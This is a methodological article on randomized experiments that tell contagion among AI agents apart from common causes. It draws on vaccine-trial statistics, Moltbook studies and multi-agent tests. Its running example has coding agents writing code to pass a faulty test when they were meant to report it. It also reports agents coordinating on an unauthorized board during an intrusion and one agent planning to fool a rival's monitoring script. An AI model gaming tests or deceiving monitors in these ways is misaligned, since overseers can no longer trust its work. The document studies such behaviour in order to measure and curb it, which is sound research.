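# Randomized experiments for detecting whether behaviour spreads between AI agents

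## Why similar behaviour in many agents does not show that it spread

An AI agent is a running instance of a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, write code and send messages. Each agent has its own context, which is the text its next step depends on. Developers often run many agents at once on related work, and these agents can affect one another through a shared store or a message channel. A shared store is any file, memory, repository or board that several agents can read and write. A message channel carries text directly from one agent to another. Agents that share one store form a group, which statisticians call a cluster.

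When many agents in one environment start doing the same unwanted thing, one explanation is contagion, in which one agent's behaviour causes another to behave the same way. The other is a common cause, meaning a shared model, prompt, task or event that makes agents act alike without influencing each other. The two need different remedies, since cleaning up a shared file stops contagion through that file but does not fix a badly worded task. Records of what the agents did usually cannot separate the two explanations, but randomized experiments can, because the experimenter randomly assigns what each agent can read, write or receive.

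In 2026, OpenAI agents with separate tasks turned up on the same unauthorized message board and used it to coordinate during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents could influence one another once they were on the board, but that does not explain how they all came to it. An unnoticed channel may have carried the board's location from agent to agent. Their tasks may also have had some input in common, each agent may have found the board alone, or the location may have been on the public web. Wu and colleagues point out that the convergence alone is consistent with all of these explanations.

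### Copies that act alike without copying

Identical choices are much weaker evidence of copying among agents that run the same model than among people. If eighteen colleagues all gave a new folder the same odd name, one would usually be right to suspect copying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop".

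These agents shared a forum and a repository, so the count alone does not strictly rule out copying, though they started at the same time and so had little chance to copy. A writers' workshop from the same company gives firmer evidence. Agents there had no guidance on what to write about, yet several of them, in several runs (complete executions from a fresh start), called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If the runs were separate, no agent could have read a title from another run, so the repetition across runs must come from what the agents had in common to begin with.

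According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, context, and scaffolding (the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools), so agents that share all three tend to act alike, even when they have a vast number of options. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real-world use, which will have different makers and histories.

Contagion is also a plausible explanation for similar behaviour. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports controlled tests in which agents adopted beliefs from other agents. The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve and depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source was, and what the agent already believed.

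Even in a small experiment, it can be hard to tell whether a behaviour spread between agents or arose in each one separately. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, sellers matched each other's prices to the penny after all direct message channels were removed. Anthropic attributes the match to a public listings board that every seller could see, which may well be right. But the sellers also had identical wholesale costs, and identical agents with identical costs might settle on the same price without looking at the board. Running the game without the board would help distinguish between these explanations.

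### Eight hundred coding agents

Suppose a company runs 800 coding agents in 40 groups of 20. Each group has a shared notes file that its members read and add to as they work. Every agent must get a program to pass a set of tests, one of which has a known fault that makes it demand a wrong result. Agents should report the fault, but some write code to satisfy the faulty test instead, and the company counts this behaviour.

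In 20 of the 40 groups, 8 of the 20 agents in each show the behaviour, or 40%. In the other 20 groups, no agent does. Overall, 160 of the 800 agents show it, or 20%.

Chance alone does not produce a pattern like this. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of showing the behaviour, a group of 20 would have no cases with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The expected number of groups without cases would then be about 0.5 out of 40, but the company has 20. So something operates at the level of the group. The notes file could be responsible, but at least two explanations fit the pattern.

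Under the trigger account, the task comes in two versions, and half the groups get one whose wording encourages agents to pass every test by any means. Of the agents given this version, 40% write the bad code, each independently of the others. None of the agents given the other version do. The notes file does not affect their behaviour.

In the copying explanation, one agent in each affected group finds the trick and records it in the notes file as a working solution. Seven of the other 19 agents read the note and do the same, which brings the group's total to eight.

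Suppose the company now restricts the stores so that each agent has its own notes file, which no other agent can read or write. If the trigger account is right, the same agents will still show the behaviour, but if the copying account is right, only the 20 originators will.

| | Trigger account | Copying account |
|---|---|---|
| Affected groups, stores open | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Cases in each affected group, stores open | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
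| Cases overall, stores open | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Cases overall, stores sealed | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |

A result between 2.5% and 20% would suggest that both processes contribute.

Real counts would vary from group to group, but wide variation would not by itself show that agents copied each other. If each agent in a triggered group decides separately, the number of cases will vary around eight, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The counts would vary more than this if copying caught on in some groups and died out in others, but also if the task came in several versions that tempted agents to different degrees.

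### Why more observation does not help

The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing of optics could not tell from watching whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or some outside event moves both. Even a sample of unlimited size would not solve the problem.

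The algebra is short. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, starts from a linear model in which a person's behaviour depends partly on the average behaviour of a group and partly on other factors. For the coding agents, let *m* be the share of a group that shows the behaviour. Let *z* be 1 in the affected groups and 0 elsewhere, standing for whatever the members of an affected group have in common. An agent's chance of showing the behaviour is then

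β*m* + γ*z*,

where β is the pull of the group and γ is the chance that an agent in an affected group would act this way with no pull from others. The average of these chances over the group has to equal *m* itself. So *m* = β*m* + γ*z*, which gives

*m* = γ*z* / (1 − β).

In the affected groups, *m* is 0.4. Both the trigger account and the copying account fit this value, because *m* = γ / (1 − β). In the trigger account, β = 0 and γ = 0.4. In the copying account, one agent in 20 is an originator, so γ = 0.05, and β = 0.875, which gives 0.05 / 0.125 = 0.4. Any β from 0 to just under 1 fits the data perfectly if γ = 0.4(1 − β), such as β = 0.5 with γ = 0.2. Sealing the stores forces β to zero, so *m* then equals γ.

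Manski proves that β cannot be recovered in this model whenever the other factors depend only on which group a person belongs to, as the task version does here. If those factors also vary within groups and are moderately related to membership, a researcher who already knows who influences whom can sometimes recover β from the data.

Besides group averages, the company has logs of which agent opened the notes file, when, and what it did next. If agent B writes code for the faulty test an hour after reading agent A's note about the trick, an engineer might see that as evidence of copying.

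When one agent does something before another, that order does not show that the behaviour spread from the first to the second. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two friends, Cam and Sam, who are students in a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants replace the gym and the grocery store. Cam gains weight at once, and Sam holds out for months before gaining weight during the winter exams. The neighbourhood caused both changes, even though one followed the other. Similarly, agents can reach the same faulty test at different times, so one will react to it before the others even if none of them influences another.

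Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on individuals and their ties are not enough to tell whether behaviour spread. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. But the two may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

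Their proof concerns a hidden trait, such as a taste for thrills, that affects both who forms ties with whom and how each person behaves. Joey's past behaviour carries information about Joey's trait. Because people with similar traits form ties, Joey's trait carries information about Ian's. Ian's trait affects what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. This remains true even if the analysis includes Ian's own past behaviour or assumes that all the relationships are linear.

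Agents are tied to each other by the store of notes they share. Suppose a scheduler groups agents that work on the same part of a codebase. Agents that read the same notes then also face the same tests, so reading a note about the trick predicts using it, whether or not the note has any effect. Shalizi and Thomas say it would help to measure either the traits that drive the behaviour or the traits that shape the ties. A company can do this more easily than a sociologist because it knows its models, its prompts and its rule for forming groups. But it still has to know which feature of a task matters, and people easily overlook a stray phrase that leads agents to use the trick. Knowing how the groups formed also doesn't account for later events that affect a whole group, such as a broken tool.

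### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents debated their own consciousness and founded a religion called "Crustafarianism". Many observers saw this as a society of machines in which ideas spread from agent to agent.

Much of the similar behaviour among agents on the forum Moltbook had a cause outside the forum. Moltbook agents wake on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself posts at fairly even intervals. A person who prompts the agent disturbs this rhythm. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used post timing to look for human prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had the regular timing of an autonomous agent and 54.8% had the irregular timing that suggests human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous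 agent. Four accounts, closely coordinated in time, produced 32% of all comments.

Timing is indirect evidence, and it was not associated with promotional wording or with the account owners' profiles. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand and the accounts with irregular timing came back first. If the classification is even roughly right, human operators are a common cause that readers can't see in the posts. One operator who prompts a hundred agents in an afternoon creates a burst of similar posts without any agent influencing another.

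*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts within many specialized forums on Moltbook grew more alike over 18 weeks, as one would expect if agents picked up local habits. But agents that stayed for a long time did not converge. Newcomers' first posts were already closer in meaning to the forum they chose than to a random one, scoring 0.47 against 0.34 on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Agents that fitted in also stayed active somewhat longer. Posts within the forums therefore seem to have grown more alike because agents sorted themselves, which is the Ian and Joey problem again. The data cannot show why the agents did so, because they do not include system prompts, the standing instructions that define each agent.

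Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether an agent's posts become more similar to a post after the agent comments on it. To allow for news that affects everyone, they made the same comparison with a random post from the same day, and found hardly any difference. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, reasoned that if mood spread over days, the mood of one day's posts should correlate more strongly with the mood of the next day's comments than with that of the same day's comments. The two correlations were almost identical.

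By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over one month, calls conflict "contagious" within threads because threads with early hostile posts tend to have more conflict in later replies. Similarly, Ben Chaabane and colleagues found that about 30% of replies to negative posts and comments were negative, compared with about 20% of comments in general. Hostility may spread within a thread, but a thread about fraud might also draw angry replies from agents that would have been angry about fraud anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require an intervention, such as hiding the early hostile posts from randomly chosen agents.

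### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians state such questions in terms of potential outcomes, meaning what a unit would do under a given treatment, whether or not it receives that treatment. A coding agent has one potential outcome with an open store and another with a sealed store, and the difference between them is the effect of the store on that agent. Nobody can observe both, because the agent works under only one condition. Running the agent again under the other condition comes close, but a language model samples its text at random, so the two runs could differ even if the store had no effect.

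The usual theory also assumes no interference, meaning that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, so each unit has just two potential outcomes. This is often reasonable in a drug trial, since one patient's pill does not lower another's blood pressure. The assumption can fail badly among agents that share a store. As Ogburn explains, a unit's outcome then depends on the treatment of every unit in the population. Even if only agents in the same group influence each other, a group of 20 agents with two possible treatments each allows 2²⁰ combinations, so each agent has more than a million potential outcomes.

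Suppose the copying account is correct, and the company warns only one agent in an affected group against the trick. If that agent happens to be the originator, it writes no note, and none of the eight cases occurs. Comparing the warned agent with the 19 unwarned agents would then show no effect, because there are no cases in either group, even though the warning prevented all eight. The warning changed the behaviour of seven agents that did not receive it. This effect of one agent's treatment on other agents is called interference, and here contagion causes it.

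Random assignment makes it possible to account for common causes. If the company draws lots to choose which 20 of its 40 groups get sealed stores, then on the trigger account about 10 of the 20 groups with the tempting task will land on each side, and only rarely fewer than 7 or more than 13. This holds even if no one at the company knows that the task has two versions. Drawing lots balances both known and hidden causes on average, and we can calculate how large an imbalance to expect by chance. A gap as wide as that between 20% and 2.5% would then be hard to attribute to the tasks.

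Randomization does not deal with interference, which the experimenter has to handle by choosing suitable units and treatments. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that large systems of interacting agents make causal inference both essential and harder.

One practical difficulty is that agents may be able to influence each other by more than one route. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) compared 30 pairs of twelve-agent networks. Every network started with misleading reports, but agents could publish their own reports in only one network of each pair. Violations of the rules on evidence or permission reached 40.0% of downstream agents in both conditions. Private handoffs between agents stayed open in both, so this result does not rule out spread. It shows only that publication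 added nothing measurable to the existing routes.

Interaction also changes what counts as one observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) compared sets of eight agents with the same model and system prompt. In some sets the agents talked for 30 rounds, and in others they did not. Talking shifted the agents' answers to a personality questionnaire unrelated to the discussion by about 0.18 rating-scale points per trait. Agents that wrote alone, using the same number of model calls, showed much of the same shift, so not all of it came from their partners. But agents that talk share a history, so Zheng and colleagues count each interacting population as one observation. By that standard, the company with 800 coding agents has at most 40 independent observations.

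## Defining the effect to be measured

An estimand is the exact quantity an experimenter wants to estimate, and an experiment on spread has several possible estimands. Suppose the company with 800 coding agents seeds some of them, meaning it gives them the unwanted behaviour or material that induces it. It could compare seeded agents with unseeded agents in the same group, or compare unseeded agents in different groups. These comparisons measure different effects and can give opposite results, so a patch that protects agents can appear to harm them.

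### Four effects of treating part of a group

The standard terms come from the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran, who defined four effects in 2008 with vaccine trials in mind. People in these trials belong to separate groups, such as villages, and the disease spreads within groups but not between them. The same set-up fits agents when each group has one shared store and no channel to other groups.

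A group's saturation, *s*, is the share of its agents that the experimenter seeds. In a group with saturation *s*, let *m*₁(*s*) be the average chance that a seeded agent shows the behaviour, *m*₀(*s*) the average chance for an unseeded agent, and *m*(*s*) the average chance across all agents. Each is an average over the possible choices of which agents to seed.

Suppose the company seeds 5 of the 20 agents in half of its groups and none in the other half. In the seeded groups, 60% of seeded agents and 16% of unseeded agents write code for the faulty test. In the groups without seeds, 8% of agents do.

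| Effect | Definition | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *m*₁(*s*) − *m*₀(*s*) | Seeded and unseeded agents at the same saturation | 60% − 16% = 44 points |
| Spillover (indirect) | *m*₀(*s*) − *m*₀(0) | Unseeded agents in groups with and without seeds | 16% − 8% = 8 points |
| Total | *m*₁(*s*) − *m*₀(0) | Seeded agents and agents in groups without seeds | 60% − 8% = 52 points |
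| Overall | *m*(*s*) − *m*(0) | All agents in groups with and without seeds | 27% − 8% = 19 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. The overall effect is a weighted average of the total and spillover effects. In a seeded group, a quarter of the agents are subject to the total effect and the rest only to the spillover effect, so the overall effect is 0.25 × 52 + 0.75 × 8 = 19. If agents do not affect each other, the spillover effect is zero and the total effect equals the direct effect. The same definitions work for any two saturations and for treatments other than seeding.

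Papers differ in the names and signs they give these effects. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (Basse and Feller, 2017) calls the total effect the primary effect. It analyses a trial in Philadelphia in which some parents got letters about one child's absences from school, so its spillover effect is the effect on that child's siblings. Buchanan's *Causal Inference and Networks* subtracts the untreated outcome from the treated one, as the table does. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes due to Infectious Disease Interventions* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, so a successful vaccine has positive effects.

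The overall effect also depends on how the experimenter picks the agents, which Basse and Feller find somewhat awkward. Seeding five agents at random might do much less than seeding the five that write most in the notes file.

All the effects in the table except the direct effect compare groups at two saturations. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) defines an indirect effect that needs only one saturation. If the experimenter treats each unit independently with the same probability, the paper's direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes with that probability.

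### Spillover without contagion

A spillover effect shows that treating some agents changed others, but this may happen without the treated agents ever showing the behaviour. Suppose the experimenter plants the trick in agent A's instructions, and A copies its instructions into the shared notes file before starting work. A then reports the faulty test honestly and never uses the trick. Agent B reads the copied text and uses the trick. Seeding A changed B, which is a spillover effect, but it is not contagion because A never showed the behaviour.

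*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) calls this direct interference, because one individual's treatment affects another without first changing the treated individual's own behaviour. It also describes allocational interference, in which the treatment determines who is grouped with whom. This would happen among agents if the seeding altered their prompts and a scheduler grouped them by prompt.

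Direct interference and contagion can produce the same spillover effect. Suppose A shows the behaviour in 60% of runs when seeded and never otherwise, and B shows it in 5% of runs when A has no seed. If there is only direct interference, and the planted text always leaks into the store and raises B's chance to 20% whatever A does, the spillover effect is 15 percentage points. If there is only contagion, nothing leaks, but B's chance rises to, say, 30% when A shows the behaviour. B then shows it in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of runs, so the spillover effect is again 15 percentage points.

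A little algebra separates the two routes. Let *b*(*x*, *y*) be B's chance of showing the behaviour when *x* records whether A has the seed and *y* records whether A shows the behaviour. Write *y*₁ for what A does with the seed and *y*₀ for what A does without it. Averaged over runs, the spillover effect on B is

*b*(1, *y*₁) − *b*(0, *y*₀) = [*b*(1, *y*₁) − *b*(1, *y*₀)] + [*b*(1, *y*₀) − *b*(0, *y*₀)].

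The left-hand bracket measures contagion, because only A's behaviour changes in it, and the right-hand bracket measures the leak, because only the seed changes. *Symmetric Treatment Decomposition Of Spillover Effects* (2017) likewise splits spillover effects into direct and indirect components.

The term *b*(1, *y*₀) is hard to estimate because it describes a run that nobody observes directly, in which A has the seed but behaves as if it did not. Ogburn and VanderWeele set out the conditions under which its average can still be estimated from data. Random seeding is not enough, because it randomizes A's seed but not A's behaviour. A's behaviour and B's must also have no hidden common cause, and nothing that the seeding changes may influence both. If a seeded agent clogged the test server, for example, and slow tests made both agents more likely to cut corners, the two parts of the effect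 could not be separated. Keeping the planted text out of everything that A can write is usually easier, and it makes the right-hand bracket zero by design.

### No interference before the first case

*Identification of causal intervention effects under contagion* (Cai, Loh and Crawford, 2019) bases its definitions on the fact that contagion takes time. It considers pairs of people in which either person may be vaccinated, and either can catch a disease from outside the pair and then pass it to the other. For agents, the counterpart of a vaccine is a patch, such as an added instruction intended to prevent the behaviour.

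An agent is a case once it has shown the behaviour. Each agent has a time at which it would become a case without its partner's influence. If the partner becomes a case before then, the agent's remaining wait may change. The key idea of Cai and colleagues is that there can be no interference before the first case, because neither agent has anything to pass on. Until then, each agent's timing depends only on its own patch.

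Let *P*(*w*; *x*, *v*) be the chance that an agent is a case by the end of the run if its partner becomes one at time *w*. The variable *x* is 1 if the agent has the patch and 0 if not, and *v* is defined the same way for the partner. We can define three effects from *P*, each by changing one of *w*, *x* and *v* and holding the other two fixed.

The contagion effect is *P*(*w*; *x*, *v*) − *P*(*w*′; *x*, *v*), where *w* is earlier than *w*′. It is positive if an agent is more likely to become a case when its partner becomes one sooner.

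The susceptibility effect, *P*(*w*; 1, *v*) − *P*(*w*; 0, *v*), is the effect of the patch on the agent that has it, given the same exposure. It is negative if the patch protects the agent.

The infectiousness effect is *P*(*w*; *x*, 1) − *P*(*w*; *x*, 0). It measures whether a partner that has become a case passes on less of the behaviour because of its own patch.

Cai and colleagues also define versions of these effects in which the partner becomes a case when it naturally would, with or without the patch. With these definitions, the spillover effect of patching the partner equals the infectiousness effect minus the contagion effect. The infectiousness effect covers the possibility that a patched partner may pass on less once it is a case, and the contagion effect covers the possibility that it may become a case later or not at all. The contagion effect has a minus sign because it subtracts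 the later time from the earlier one, while the patch moves the partner from earlier to later.

These effects hold the partner's timing fixed, which a vaccine trial cannot do. Cai and colleagues prove that data on when each member became a case can stand in for this control. Their main result is

*P*(*w*; *x*, *v*) = *F*(*w*) + [1 − *F*(*w*)] × *R*(*w*).

*F*(*w*) is the chance that the agent would have become a case by time *w* on its own. *R*(*w*) is the share that become cases by the end of the run among agents that were not cases at *w* and whose partners became cases at *w*. The analyst calculates *R*(*w*) directly from the records, using pairs with the relevant patches. To find *F*(*w*), the analyst takes *h*(*u*), the rate at which such agents become cases at time *u* in pairs that have had no case so far, and accumulates it:

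*F*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ʷ *h*(*u*) d*u*).

Suppose runs last eight hours, and agents left to themselves have a 4% chance of becoming cases by hour 2 and a 12% chance by hour 6. Of the agents still unaffected when their partner becomes a case at hour 2, 25% become cases by the end of the run. If the partner becomes a case at hour 6 instead, 10% do. The formula gives an agent's total risk as 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 28% with the early partner and 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 20.8% with the late one, so the contagion effect is 7.2 points.

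Randomizing the patches guarantees only some of the assumptions the proof requires. After adjusting for measured characteristics, the times at which two partners would become cases on their own must also be independent of each other, and the partner's own time must be independent of the agent's remaining wait. A hidden task version violates both conditions. Two agents given the tempting wording would both tend to become cases early, and the formula would count this as contagion. The experimenter therefore still has to measure or randomize common causes.

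Leaked text breaks another assumption, because it lets one agent's treatment reach the other before either has become a case. To check for leaks, an experimenter can take pairs with no case so far and compare how fast unseeded agents with seeded partners and those with unseeded partners become cases. A higher rate among those with seeded partners would suggest a leak.

The method needs the time of each case, which agent logs usually record precisely but vaccine trials often cannot. Groups larger than two are more complicated because an agent that becomes a case may affect its peers, whose behaviour may then affect others. *Causal identification of infectious disease intervention effects in a clustered population* (Cai, Kenah and Crawford, 2021) extends the three effects to groups of any size. It either fixes the other members' histories in advance or averages over the histories that would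 occur if the individual could infect nobody. An experimenter can create this last condition for an agent by letting it read the store but not write to it.

### A model of how fast cases appear

The hazard is the rate at which agents that are not yet cases become cases. A hazard of 0.02 per hour means roughly a 2% chance in the next hour. Eck, Morozova and Crawford (2019), in *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention*, write the hazard for member *j* of a group at time *t* as

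λⱼ(*t*) = exp(β*x*ⱼ + ηⱼ) × [α + Σₖ *y*ₖ(*t*) exp(γ*x*ₖ + ξₖ)],

where the sum runs over the other members *k*. The letters β and γ do not mean here what they meant in Manski's model.

The outside force, α, covers everything that can make an agent a case other than the influence of another agent in its group. It includes causes that agents share, such as a faulty test or a badly worded prompt.

The sum represents contagion. The term *y*ₖ(*t*) is 1 if agent *k* is already a case at time *t* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is zero before the first case and grows with each new one. The coefficient ξₖ sets how strongly agent *k* passes the behaviour on, and γ is the change in that strength from a patch on *k*.

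The factor in front is the susceptibility of agent *j*. In it, ηⱼ describes how prone the agent is to the behaviour, *x*ⱼ equals 1 if the agent has a patch, and β is the effect of the agent's own patch. The susceptibility effect, as a hazard ratio, is exp(β). A value below 1 means that the patch protects the agent that has it.

Suppose α is 0.01 per hour and each affected peer adds 0.03. An average unpatched agent with two affected peers has a hazard of 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.07 per hour. A patch that halves the agent's susceptibility lowers this to 0.035. If instead one of the peers has the patch, and the patch cuts that peer's contribution by two thirds, the agent's hazard is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.05.

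The model has separate terms for common causes and contagion, but it assumes that α is the same in every group. If a trigger explains the behaviour of the 800 coding agents, α is high in half of the groups and near zero in the rest, and the sum contributes nothing. An analyst who fitted a single α to those data would see cases cluster in certain groups and wrongly attribute the clustering to contagion. A model for agents must let α vary between groups and over time.

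The model also assumes that a patch reduces outside and inside risks by the same proportion. A warning not to trust the notes file might stop agents from copying the trick but not from discovering it themselves. The simulations by Cai, Loh and Crawford use separate coefficients for the two risks, which suits such a patch better.

### A protective patch that appears harmful

Eck and colleagues use their model to show that a direct effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose a company tests a patch by applying it to exactly one agent in each pair. An unpatched agent has a 10% chance of picking up the behaviour from outside the pair, and a patched agent has a 9% chance. An unpatched agent that picks up the behaviour has a 72% chance of passing it to its patched partner. Patched agents never pass it on.

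The unpatched agents can become cases only through the outside risk, so 10% of them do. A patched agent faces its own outside risk of 9%. If it escapes that, its partner may still become a case and pass the behaviour on. Its chance of becoming a case is therefore

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.10 × 0.72 = 15.6%.

The direct effect is 5.6 points in the direction of harm, even though the patch makes agents less susceptible and stops them from passing the behaviour on. The patched agents do worse because each has an unpatched partner, while every unpatched agent has a patched partner that cannot affect it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having the patch with the effect of having an unpatched partner.

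To find the patch's effect with the partner held fixed, suppose an unpatched agent would catch the behaviour from an affected, unpatched partner with probability 0.80. The patch then cuts both the outside risk and the risk from a partner by a tenth. An agent in a pair with no patches becomes a case with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.172.

| | Partner unpatched | Partner patched |
|---|---|---|
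| Agent unpatched | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| Agent patched | 15.6% | 9.0% |

The patch helps by 1.6 points in one column and 1.0 in the other, and these differences are the susceptibility effects. The experiment with one patch per pair compares the bottom left cell with the top right one. If the company instead tossed a coin for each agent, patched and unpatched agents would have the same mix of partners, and the direct effect would be 12.3% − 13.6% = −1.3 points. If it patched both agents in a pair or neither, the difference would be 9.0% − 17.2% = −8.2 points. This last difference has the right sign but greatly overstates how much the patch helps the agent that has it.

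Eck and colleagues prove the general pattern for a patch that makes agents less infectious without changing their susceptibility. Its direct effect should be zero, and it is when the experimenter treats members of a group independently. But the patch appears harmful when the experimenter treats a fixed number per group, and beneficial when the experimenter treats whole groups. With a fixed number, a patched agent always has one fewer patched peer than an unpatched agent in the same group. The imbalance is proportionally smaller in large groups: if 10 of 20 agents have the patch, patched agents have 9 patched peers and the others have 10.

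Cai, Loh and Crawford simulated a vaccine trial with 100,000 pairs and varied only the method of assignment. The vaccine's true susceptibility effect was −14 points. The direct effect was −16 points when individuals were assigned independently, −39 when both members of a pair got the same assignment, and +6 when exactly one member of each pair was vaccinated. Without contagion, the method of assignment made practically no difference.

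Eck and colleagues recommend assigning the treatment independently within groups, or averaging the outcomes of treated and untreated members over the same mix of treated peers. The averaging requires every combination to occur in the data, so it does not work when exactly one agent in each pair is patched, because no unpatched agent has an unpatched partner. They also suggest fitting the hazard model and estimating the susceptibility effect from β, if the model's assumptions are credible.

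### Which effect answers which question

The contagion effect when no agent has a patch measures whether a behaviour spreads. The spillover effect of seeding can also show this, as long as planted text cannot leak and the seeded agents take up the behaviour. If seeding does not change the seeded agents, they have nothing new to pass on, and the spillover effect will be zero however contagious the behaviour is. A company that finds no spillover should therefore check that the seeded agents took up the behaviour before concluding that it does not spread.

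It is harder to tell how strongly a behaviour spreads from a spillover effect, because the spillover effect combines the strength of contagion with the success of the seeding. When B copied A, the spillover was 15 points because A's behaviour had a 25-point effect, but the seeding changed A's behaviour in only 60% of runs. The contagion effect measures the influence of the behaviour itself. In the hazard model, exp(ξₖ) is the rate that one affected, unpatched peer adds, which the analyst can compare with α.

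Among agents that became cases, comparing how many partners of treated and untreated agents followed can give a misleading measure of spread. Cai, Loh and Crawford prove that this comparison can make a vaccine appear to reduce infectiousness even when the disease does not pass between partners at all. A protective vaccine tends to delay the infections it does not prevent, which leaves partners less time afterwards to fall ill from other sources.

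Which effect shows whether a patch helps depends on whom the patch is meant to help. For a single agent in unchanged surroundings, it is the susceptibility effect. For a company deciding how many agents to patch, it is the overall effect, which the company should measure by assigning patches as it would in the real rollout. Vaccine studies often multiply the direct effect by the number of people vaccinated and treat the result as a lower bound on the benefit to everyone. Jia and colleagues show with a simulated epidemic that the bound can fail, for instance when the disease becomes more transmissible over time.

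In the pairs, patching one agent in each lowers the share of agents that are cases from 17.2% to 12.8%, and patching both lowers it to 9.0%. Jia and colleagues give a formula that divides such gains between those who already had the treatment, those who newly get it and those who never do. When the second agent in each pair is patched too, the share of cases falls by 1.0 percentage point among the newly patched agents. It falls by 6.6 points among the agents that already had the patch, because their partners can no longer pass the behaviour to them.

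## Choosing what to randomize: reading, writing, content or time

The company with 800 coding agents could test whether its notes files spread the trick by planting the trick in some files, closing some files, replacing certain notes, or opening the files only at certain hours. Each experiment measures something different. All of them can mislead if the agents have another way to reach each other's work, so the designer should first list every route.

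### Listing the channels

Notes files, message boards and direct messages are easy to identify as channels between agents. Agents can also pass text to each other through a shared repository's commit messages, branch names and code comments, which are easier to overlook.

The designer also needs to know how long each trace lasts. In *Quine* (2026), which runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, an agent's context vanishes when its process ends. Any new agent it starts receives a separate copy of its environment variables, which hold settings. Files persist, and agents share them unless the operator isolates them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that isolate files by running each task in a sandbox with its own snapshot of the filesystem.

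For each store, the designer should record who can read it, who can write to it, and in what units agents retrieve its contents. According to *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026), even frameworks with shared memory tend to leave these rules vague. The unit limits which experiments are possible. Hiding one note is simple if agents retrieve notes one at a time, but if they read the whole file, the experimenter has to give them an edited copy.

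Some routes are hard to recognize as stores. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps selected steps from agents' past work in a shared pool and also uses them to refine the program that searches the pool. Emptying the pool would not undo those refinements. Another system merges the agents' caches (the intermediate numbers a model keeps while it processes text) into a common working memory, so influence could pass between agents without appearing in any log of messages.

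The web can also be a channel. A LessWrong post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, points out that some commercial websites turn search queries into lasting public pages. Agents that search these sites therefore leave traces for later agents. In an Anthropic test, one agent worked out that earlier agents had searched for the same puzzle.

Agents on separate machines can still affect each other. Anthropic told three agents on separate virtual machines to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The program ran on a fourth machine. One agent planned to make its version report a rival's language in a status check, so that the rival's monitoring script would identify it as the rival's own. In another experiment, agents flooded a job queue that had limited bandwidth. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Congestion like this lets agents affect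 each other without exchanging text, and it could lead many of them to adopt the same workaround at once.

Taylor and Eckles (2017) warn in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that a wrong map of who can influence whom can bias the results even when the treatment is random. An easy check is to put a unique random string in each agent's output and search every other agent's inputs for it. This finds copied text but would miss a paraphrase or a merged cache.

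### Five points of intervention

Taylor and Eckles, who write about people, separate treatments of individuals from treatments of the ties between them. Some experiments on ties randomize only whether a friend is told about a person's behaviour, not the behaviour itself. The operator of a group of agents has more control, because the operator also runs the store and decides what it contains and when it is open.

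| What the experimenter randomizes | What the comparison identifies | Main assumption | Treatment of common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Effect of a seeded agent or planted entry on other agents | Nothing planted reaches other agents by an unintended route | Balanced on average between groups |
| Who may read | Effect of access to everything in the store | Agents without access do not get the contents elsewhere | Same task, tools and hour for agents in one group |
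| What readers receive | Effect of one item, or of one group's notes | The substitute differs only in the feature under test | Same task and hour, and every agent has something to read |
| When the store is open | Effect of an open store on the same group | Earlier periods no longer affect the current one | Same model, prompts and stable task wording |
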